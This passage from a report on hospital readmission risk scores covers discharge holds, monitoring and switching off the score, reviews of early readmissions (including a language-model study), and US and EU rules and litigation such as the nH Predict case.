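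The forms took nurses under two minutes and patients two to five, but about 30% of eligible patients never had the assessment. Nurses also completed it after the team had decided on discharge, so the trial tested preparation for discharge more than the decision itself. To affect that decision, staff would have to do the assessment earlier. They should also ask the 72-year-old to rate their breathlessness after a walk, which the forms do not include.

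### Placing and resolving a hold

A clinical hold lets a nurse who is worried about a patient stop the discharge without having to win an argument. Any nurse, therapist or doctor could place one from the patient list by entering the finding in a single line. The software would then block the discharge papers until a named senior doctor had examined the patient and recorded a decision. The rota should name a deputy in case the senior doctor is in theatre or does not answer within an agreed time.

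Hospitals already have a similar safeguard for patients who suddenly get worse. *Clinical impact of implementing a rapid-response team* describes wards where nurses entered vital signs every six hours and the software calculated a warning score from them. If the score reached four points, an alert appeared on a screen at the nursing station, and the nurse called the response team with one click. One doctor worked only on these calls. The screen also showed when a patient's readings were overdue.

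A hold is less urgent than such a call and relies more on judgement, so it probably does not need a doctor with no other duties. It takes up senior doctors' time and some bed-days, and a hospital can measure both by recording how long each hold lasts and what the doctor finds.

Staff will not place holds if doing so counts against them. Managers should leave justified holds out of any comparison of doctors' lengths of stay, and disagreeing with a score should take no more typing than agreeing with it. The evidence for this is indirect. In the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists followed wrong AI results slightly more often when they thought those results would be kept in the file. The rise in nurses' ratings in the readiness trial also suggests that paperwork discourages people from reporting concerns.

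A doctor should also be able to challenge the score. *Implications of Current Litigation on the Design of AI Systems* (Mansi and Riedl, 2025) calls this contestation, a person's ability to push back against an AI system's determinations. For a readmission score, it would mean correcting a wrong input, reporting a missing one, or marking the score as misleading for a particular patient. Each report should go to the people who maintain the model, and the doctor should get a reply, because doctors will soon stop sending reports if nobody responds.

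Some decisions that doctors need to challenge are made outside the hospital. Mansi and Riedl collected 31 American lawsuits and reports of harm involving medical AI. Eleven of the 12 lawsuits concerned clinical decisions, and the study highlights insurers that use algorithms to deny care. A hold cannot make an insurer pay for another day, but a dated note of the patient's breathing rate and walking distance would give the doctor evidence for an appeal.

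### The first days at home

Some patients can reasonably go home even though a doubt remains, such as a patient with one unstable vital sign that the doctor can explain, or one whose long-standing breathlessness is slightly worse than usual. These patients should get early contact after discharge, whatever their readmission score.

The timing of deaths and readmissions is a reason to call patients within two days of discharge. Of the Texas patients who died or were readmitted within 30 days, a quarter did so within five days and half within 12. A first appointment on day seven would come too late for at least that quarter.

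Instructions about when to return work best if patients can compare their condition with something they know. The 72-year-old could go home with a note saying: "On Thursday you walked 40 metres without stopping. Call us if you can no longer do that, if you need extra pillows to breathe at night, or if your weight goes up." The note should include a phone number that someone answers at night and list the symptoms that need an ambulance.

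Trials of follow-up calls have had mixed results, and none selected patients because a doctor had doubts about the discharge. Early contact takes little staff time. If single instabilities were as common as among the Texas patients, calling everyone who had one would mean about three calls a day in a hospital with 20 medical discharges a day. But early contact cannot replace a day of treatment that the patient still needs.

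### How Duke monitored its score

Duke's published programme is an example of routine monitoring. Every quarter, a group from hospital medicine, case management, clinical operations, biostatistics and informatics reviewed a standard report on the Epic score. It covered readmissions, the spread of scores, the help that staff had arranged and the model's accuracy, with separate results for each hospital and service.

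One purpose was to check the colours, because the software needed fixed cut-offs and red would no longer mean the top quarter of patients if scores drifted upwards. Duke set its thresholds using data from early 2018, and they remained suitable through 2019. Over those two years, the AUROC varied by less than 7% across 112,409 patients. Between 21.7% and 24.8% of patients with a red score were readmitted, compared with 10% to 12% of patients overall.

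Gallagher and colleagues also report a calibration slope close to 1.0, meaning that differences in predicted risk matched differences in observed risk. Low scores could still have been inaccurate, because the slope would also be 1.0 if every patient's true odds of returning were twice the predicted odds.

The programme was adequate for a tool that allocates follow-up, but it would miss much of the harm from wrong discharges. It did not track deaths after discharge or returns to other hospitals, and it judged the model by each patient's highest score instead of the latest one. Gallagher and colleagues did not examine length of stay, so they could not have noticed if patients rated green had started going home sooner. They also gave no conditions for switching the score off.

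### Warning signs, and when to switch the score off

A hospital worried about low scores should add five measures to a report like Duke's.

| What to track | Warning sign | First thing to check |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration among low scores | More patients return than the model predicted | Missing inputs and changes in coding |
| Deaths within 30 days, including at home | Deaths rise among low-score patients while readmissions stay level | The chart of each patient who died |
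| Returns within seven days | More low-score patients return in the first week | Examinations and vital signs on the day of discharge |
| Holds, overrides and their outcomes | Holds almost stop, or few lead to treatment | Whether staff fear placing them, or the grounds are too broad |
| Results by patient group | One group returns or dies more often than predicted | Inputs missing for that group, and its threshold |

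Deaths need their own row because, as at the Adelaide hospitals, they can rise among unstable patients without a clear rise in readmissions.

A doctor may override the model by keeping a patient with a low score in hospital, or by discharging one despite an alert. For each override, the hospital should record the reason, what staff found, and whether the patient was alive and at home 30 days after discharge.

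Some warning signs are hard to detect in small groups of patients. Suppose 1,000 low-score patients leave in a quarter with an average predicted risk of 5%. The model predicts 50 returns, and if its predictions are accurate, the count should fall between about 37 and 63 in 19 quarters out of 20. A count of 75 would be a clear warning. But if 60 of these patients have heart failure, with a predicted risk of 10%, the model predicts six returns, and ten could still be due to chance. With a year's data, the hospital would expect 24 returns and could treat 34 as a warning.

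False alarms are also inevitable. A hospital that checks 20 such figures each quarter will see about one every six months, so the first response to a warning should be to read some charts and check the data.

No published trial shows when a hospital should switch a readmission score off. These conditions would be reasonable:

- Hide the score the same day if a data feed fails, or if the supplier changes the model before the hospital has tested the new version.
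- Hide it the same day if it contributed to serious harm and the same thing could happen to the next patient.
- Hide it for one group of patients if their low scores are clearly too low, even if the overall results look good.
- Hide it for everyone if low-score patients return or die more often than expected for two quarters in a row and recalibration does not solve the problem.

One named person on each shift should have the authority to do this without waiting for a committee. The software can keep calculating the scores without displaying them, so that the hospital can test a repair. Case managers will need another way to choose whom to call, such as calling every heart failure patient.

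Staff may keep making a risk score's mistakes after they stop using it. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, had volunteers classify images of tissue for a fictitious disease. A simulated AI was right about most images but always wrong about one type. In the first experiment, students misclassified an average of 2.2 of the ten images of that type with its advice and 0.7 without it. In a second experiment, people who had worked with the AI kept making the same errors when they no longer had its advice. The participants were not clinicians and the task was artificial, but telling staff which patients the score was wrong about would be an easy precaution.

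### Investigating one bad discharge

Suppose the 72-year-old goes home on day three and returns on day five with fluid in the lungs. The hospital should first save what staff could see at the time, including the score, the time-stamped inputs, and the log of who opened the record. It should also ask the nurse and the doctor what they remember before the two discuss the case.

Graham, Dike and colleagues (2017), in *Preventability of early vs. late readmissions in an academic medical center*, provide a method for the next step. They selected 120 readmissions to a Boston hospital, half within seven days of discharge and half between days 8 and 30. Two researchers summarised each case and removed anything that revealed when the patient had come back. Two hospital doctors then read every summary and rated seven possible causes, including diagnostic errors, problems with medicines, and errors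 in managing the patient's care, from 1 to 6 on how far each had led to the readmission and how preventable it was. A readmission counted as preventable if a cause scored at least 4 on both scales, and a third doctor settled disagreements.

The reviewers judged 20% of the early readmissions and 10% of the late ones preventable. That difference could be due to chance, but the early readmissions had significantly higher preventability scores, and management errors played a larger part in them. Twelve per cent of the patients who returned early had shown a change in mental state in the 24 hours before discharge, compared with none of those who returned late. These results support tracking seven-day returns, but a hospital should not assume that an early return means someone made a mistake, since the reviewers judged four out of five unpreventable.

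To investigate whether the score had an effect, the hospital should remove it from the summary too. The reviewers could read the record up to discharge and say whether they would have sent the patient home, then read about the return. Reviewers in the Boston study read about both stays together, and knowing that a patient came back can make the earlier decision look worse than it was.

The reviewers should see the score and the log only after that. If the doctor never opened the score, it probably did not affect the decision. If the doctor saw a green label at 8 a.m. and recorded no examination before discharging the patient at 10, the label may have contributed, though one case cannot prove it. The reviewers should also look at similar patients who went home and did well, because warning signs are common. In the Boston study, 37% of the early returners had an abnormal vital sign or severe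 pain in their last 24 hours in hospital, but so did 30% of the late returners.

A language model can help check whether the same thing has happened to other patients. In *AI-Assisted Hypothesis Generation for Hospital Quality Improvement*, Vossler, Feng and colleagues (2026) used one to look for preventable causes of readmission at Zuckerberg San Francisco General. For each patient, the model read notes from the first stay, later clinic visits and the readmission. It listed possible causes, each with a confidence level and links to evidence for and against it in the chart. Doctors, nurses and quality staff helped refine the model's instructions over several rounds.

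The team then ran the model on 500 readmissions of patients with heart failure, COPD, pneumonia or a heart attack. It found possible causes in 484 of them, and the team grouped these causes into 22 themes. The themes included all three categories from the hospital's earlier manual review of heart failure patients and seven new themes, such as poor management of COPD. The manual review had taken about 100 hours of staff time for 25 patients, while the model took about half an hour for all 500, after roughly 15 hours of expert work to refine and check it.

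Experts rated the suggested causes on a five-point scale, and the model's ratings were within one point of theirs 71% of the time, but two people rating at random, with each score equally likely, would agree that closely 52% of the time. On 20 causes that five experts all rated, the experts agreed with each other 72.5% of the time and with the model 65%, a difference that could be due to chance. The experts saw the model's reasoning before rating the causes, which may have influenced them, and they did not search the full charts for causes it had missed.

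Vossler and colleagues therefore treat the model's findings as hypotheses. If it identified 30 heart failure patients who had gone home without a recorded walk, the hospital would still need to read their charts and check how often a recorded walk was also missing for patients who did not return. It would also have to review deaths at home, because the San Francisco team examined only readmissions. The model cannot detect anything left out of the records, so if a nurse saw the 72-year-old stop for breath but did not record it, only an interview would reveal it.

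## Rules and responsibility for the discharge

No US federal rule seems to set how much weight a doctor may give a readmission score. Several rules affect that weight indirectly by determining whether a regulator reviews the software, what its developer must disclose, and what a hospital must do for a patient who is about to leave. If the 72-year-old goes home too early and is harmed, a court would probably apply ordinary negligence law.

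### When the software is a medical device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software for diagnosing or treating disease. In 2016, Congress excluded some software that advises health professionals from the definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets that exclusion. This guidance is dated 29 January 2026 and replaced a version issued three weeks earlier. The FDA website lists it as final, but the guidance does not bind companies or the agency.

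Software must meet all four conditions in the table to be exempt. The last two columns are an interpretation of the guidance, not FDA rulings.

| Condition | 30-day readmission score | "Discharge today" recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Does not analyse medical images, or signals or patterns from monitoring equipment | Met if it uses only diagnoses, test results and occasional vital signs | The same |
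| Works from medical information | Usually met | Doubtful if it counts how often staff print notes |
| Supports a professional's decision without directing it | Probably met, or FDA would probably not enforce the rules | Probably not met |
| Lets the professional review the basis for its advice | Depends on what the developer discloses | The same |

Under the first condition, the FDA treats routine vital signs taken at separate times differently from continuous measurements. A model that used a breathing rate counted by a nurse could therefore remain exempt, but one that analysed the output of a chest sensor would be a device.

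The third condition has changed most. FDA's 2022 guidance treated a risk score for a specific disease as a specific output, which failed the condition, according to National Law Review's *FDA Issues Final Guidance*. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) recounts critics' complaints that FDA was adding limits Congress had not written. FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

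FDA's examples of such software include a score for the risk of future heart attacks and similar events, and an estimate of the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant. A score for the risk of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours would still be a device. A 30-day readmission score is closer to the first two.

A message telling the doctor to discharge the patient today looks more like a directive. The concession for cases with only one appropriate option would not clearly apply, because keeping a breathless patient in hospital for another day is also reasonable. Software that gave such a message would probably count as a medical device.

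Another part of the same law exempts administrative software, including programs for managing admissions and population health. A hospital's developer might rely on that exemption for a score that only allocates phone calls or a forecast that only helps plan bed capacity. Because the exemption depends on the software's intended use, the same calculation could be exempt as a planning tool but regulated as a discharge tool.

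For the fourth condition, FDA recommends a plain-language account of the inputs, the development data and the validation results, even if the algorithm is proprietary. It also recommends that the output identify missing or unexpected input values. Epic did not let Duke publish its model's variables, but the model could still meet this condition if Epic showed them to the clinicians who used the score.

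Hospitals can use an exempt score without the FDA checking its accuracy. A model could meet all four conditions for exemption, with its inputs clearly explained, and still not include breathlessness.

### What developers must disclose

A separate federal programme certifies EHR software. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals use certified products, according to the National Law Review. The programme's HTI-1 rule requires disclosures about predictive tools. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes the rule's definition of these tools as technology that derives "relationships from training data" and produces a prediction, classification or recommendation. That definition covers boosted trees and probably LACE too, because van Walraven and colleagues derived LACE's points from a regression on past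 patients.

HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists what developers had to make available by 31 December 2024. The list includes the tool's output, its intended and out-of-scope uses, descriptions of the training and test data, and whether it uses demographic or social information. Users must be able to read this in plain language, on the screen or through a link.

The entry for out-of-scope uses could help the 72-year-old's doctor most. A developer could use it to warn against using the score to decide whether a patient is fit to leave. But a doctor may never follow the link, and the rule does not require the hospital to put the warning beside the score.

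Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that the duty applies to predictive tools that developers supply as part of certified software. It therefore seems not to cover a model that a hospital builds for itself, like the one San Francisco introduced in 2024.

A proposed federal rule called HTI-5 would completely remove the requirements for these disclosures, known as "model cards", along with 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, according to ONC's summary, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that ONC, the federal office that runs the programme, cites a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. In a letter of 27 February 2026 about the proposal, the California Attorney General's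 Office (2026) compared the cards to nutrition labels.

Developers must still make the HTI-1 disclosures, because the proposed decision-support change would take effect only on the date of the final rule, according to ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart*. In case the requirement is removed, a hospital can write the same disclosures into its contract with the supplier.

### Discrimination by a score

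Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 regulation applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools", whether or not they are automated. Since 1 May 2025, hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use any of these characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using those tools.

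A hospital that adopted the model by Po and colleagues would have to examine it because it uses age and sex. LACE has no input for race, sex or age, though someone could argue that its disease count measures disability. Yet in Maryland and Florida, Black patients with low LACE scores were readmitted slightly more often than White patients with low scores, a difference that a search for listed inputs would not find. The general ban on discrimination still applies to how a hospital uses LACE, which is a good reason to check results by group for every score.

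### Planning the discharge, and appealing against it

To take part in Medicare, hospitals must identify, early in the stay, patients who are likely to suffer harm after discharge without adequate planning. A readmission score can help identify them. But hospitals must also plan the discharge of any patient whose doctor asks for it, even if the score is low.

The same condition requires a hospital to re-evaluate patients regularly and change the plan if their health changes. If the 72-year-old could walk comfortably on day two but not on day three, staff should revisit the plan. A registered nurse, a social worker or another qualified person must develop the plan or supervise its development. Hospitals must also review a sample of their discharge plans from time to time, including plans for patients who came back within 30 days. The condition does not mention deaths at home, so a hospital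 that reviewed only the cases Medicare names would miss them.

Medicare inpatients can ask for a fast independent review of their discharge. The hospital must give them a notice of this right within two days of admission and, unless the stay is very short, another copy in the last two days before they leave. A patient who disagrees with the discharge can call the reviewer, a Quality Improvement Organization, no later than the day of discharge. The hospital must then explain its reasons in writing by noon on the day after the reviewer contacts it. The reviewer decides within one day of receiving the information it needs.

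A patient who appeals in time can stay until noon on the day after the reviewer decides, without paying for the extra days apart from the usual deductibles and co-payments. The hospital must show that the discharge is right. A dated record of the 72-year-old's walk and breathing rate would give the reviewer much better evidence than a readmission score.

The rules also protect a doctor's objection. If a hospital wants to discharge a patient in traditional Medicare but the doctor disagrees, the hospital can ask the same body to review the case. A Medicare Advantage insurer must get the agreement of the doctor responsible for the patient's hospital care before it discharges the patient to a lower level of care. These rules help less when the doctor agrees to the discharge and only a nurse is worried, so hospitals still need their own way for nurses to put a discharge on hold.

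### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 26 May 2021, covers software that its manufacturer intends for purposes such as diagnosis, treatment, prediction or prognosis of disease. European law has no general exemption for decision support that a doctor can check. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health, and class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm.

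A manufacturer could argue that a score for allocating phone calls has no medical purpose. That argument would be much harder to make for software sold to help decide who can go home, since a wrong discharge can kill a patient. An independent assessment body must usually examine products in class IIa or higher before they go on sale.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI in devices that need such an assessment, which it classes as high-risk. People who oversee a high-risk system must be able to disregard or reverse its output, and under the Act they should remain aware of automation bias. A hospital that changes an AI system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk can take on the legal duties of a provider. A hospital that turned a follow-up score into a discharge tool might therefore become responsible for it as a manufacturer is.

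The Act as adopted in 2024 applies these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as 2 August 2028. A month later, it proposed changes to the device rules that would stop most of these duties from applying directly to medical devices. Hospitals should therefore check the amended texts before relying on the 2027 date.

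A new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defects, even without proof of negligence. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so it will not cover the versions of a score that hospitals already use.

### The nH Predict litigation

The best-known American lawsuit over the use of a prediction to end care is against an insurer. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, reports that UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. Lokken's family then paid for nearly a year of care, until he died. His estate and other patients sued UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth in November 2023.

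The tool nH Predict compares a patient with similar past patients to estimate how much care the patient will need after leaving hospital. In a complaint summarised in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), patients allege that UnitedHealth used this estimate in place of doctors' judgement to decide coverage, and made employees follow it under threat of dismissal. They also allege that more than 90% of the denials were reversed on appeal.

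That figure has been called a "90% error rate", but it covers only denials that patients appealed. Potter, a critic of the industry, says the complaint puts the share who appealed at about 0.2%. At that rate, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. The other 9,980 patients may have had weaker cases, or may have been too ill or discouraged to appeal, so the 90% figure does not show how often the insurer was wrong.

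In 2024, UnitedHealth denied any use of nH Predict, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota. A spokesperson for Optum, a UnitedHealth business, told Becker's that the tool is a guide to the help a patient may need but does not make coverage decisions.

On 13 February 2025, Judge John Tunheim let two of the seven claims against UnitedHealth proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith. UnitedHealth's plan documents said that clinical staff and physicians made the decisions, so the court could examine whether the company kept that promise. Federal Medicare law displaced the other five claims, because deciding them would have meant judging coverage under state law.

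The patients had not completed Medicare's four levels of appeal, which is normally required before a lawsuit. The judge excused them because they alleged irreparable harm and said the company had made the appeals process futile. The court had to treat the allegations as true at that stage, so it did not decide whether they were.

In March 2026, the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about nH Predict's design, its aims and the company's oversight of it, but not the source code. The same *Order* (2026) cites a Senate report, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing does not show that the tool caused the rise. The court left for later the question of whether UnitedHealth used nH Predict to decide coverage.

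In its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the court gave the patients until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent a wider class, and expected the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Those dates may have changed. At a hearing on 1 September, the court extended the patients' deadline for expert evidence to 14 October and told both sides to propose changes to the rest of the timetable (*Minute Entry*, 2026).

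The court also let UnitedHealth add a new defence at that hearing. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) describes it as based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The patients want compensation for insurance premiums that they say were too high for the service they received. A similar suit against Humana is also at an early stage. Its *Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in July, set a deadline of 15 October for the patients' expert reports on whether the case could proceed as a class action.

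nH Predict and a hospital's readmission score answer different questions. nH Predict estimates how much care a patient will need, and the dispute is about who pays for time in a nursing facility. A readmission score estimates whether a patient will return to hospital. The similarity lies in the alleged misuse, in which an average for similar patients outweighs a doctor's judgement of one patient.

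Medicare's rules already restrict how insurers can use predictions in coverage decisions. Decisions on medical necessity must consider the patient's medical history, doctors' recommendations and clinical notes, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota notes. In February 2024, CMS told Medicare Advantage insurers that a predicted length of stay cannot by itself justify ending post-hospital care. There seems to be no equally direct federal statement about hospitals that discharge a patient because of a low readmission score.

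### Who may be liable

In the United States, a patient who sues a doctor for negligence generally has to prove that the doctor's care fell below the standard of a reasonably careful colleague and that this caused harm. A doctor who watched the 72-year-old stop for breath, ordered no tests and signed the discharge could not expect a low score to be a complete defence, because the doctor had better evidence about the patient's breathing than the score provided.

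Keeping the patient despite a low score can also lead to a claim, for example if the patient falls or catches an infection on the extra day. The patient would have to show that a careful doctor would have discharged them sooner. This would be difficult if the notes recorded new breathlessness, a planned scan and a time to review the decision. The doctor therefore has a legal reason to record the finding, whether the patient stays or goes home.

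Causation may be the harder part of a claim over an early discharge. The hypothetical patient from the first section had a 12% risk of readmission if sent home today and a 6% risk if sent home after another day of treatment. Of 100 such patients sent home today, 12 return, but six of them would have returned even with the extra day. If one of the 12 sues, the chance that the early discharge caused the return is 50%, just short of the usual standard of "more likely than not". Some states also allow compensation for losing a chance of a better outcome, which would help this patient.

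A hospital may be liable for its employees' mistakes, although many American doctors are independent contractors rather than employees. In many states, it can also be liable for its own failures. A patient's lawyer might point to a green label that staff read as clearance, a model that the hospital never tested on its own patients, or nurses' warnings that managers ignored. The nH Predict order suggests that a court could make a hospital disclose its monitoring reports and committee papers. The risk of disclosure is a poor reason not to monitor a score, since a hospital that never checked would have to explain why.

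Developers are harder to sue, partly because American courts have not agreed on whether software is a "product" under strict product liability law. A developer can also argue that a professional made the final decision, that the hospital used the score outside its stated purpose, or that the contract made the hospital responsible. Those arguments would be weaker if the developer had sold the score as a way to free beds, or knew that its low scores were wrong and did not tell the hospital.

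No published American court decision seems to have settled whether it is negligent to follow a low readmission score or to override one, or how the hospital and the model's developer should share liability. The nH Predict case may not answer these questions either, because its surviving claims depend on what UnitedHealth promised in its plan documents.
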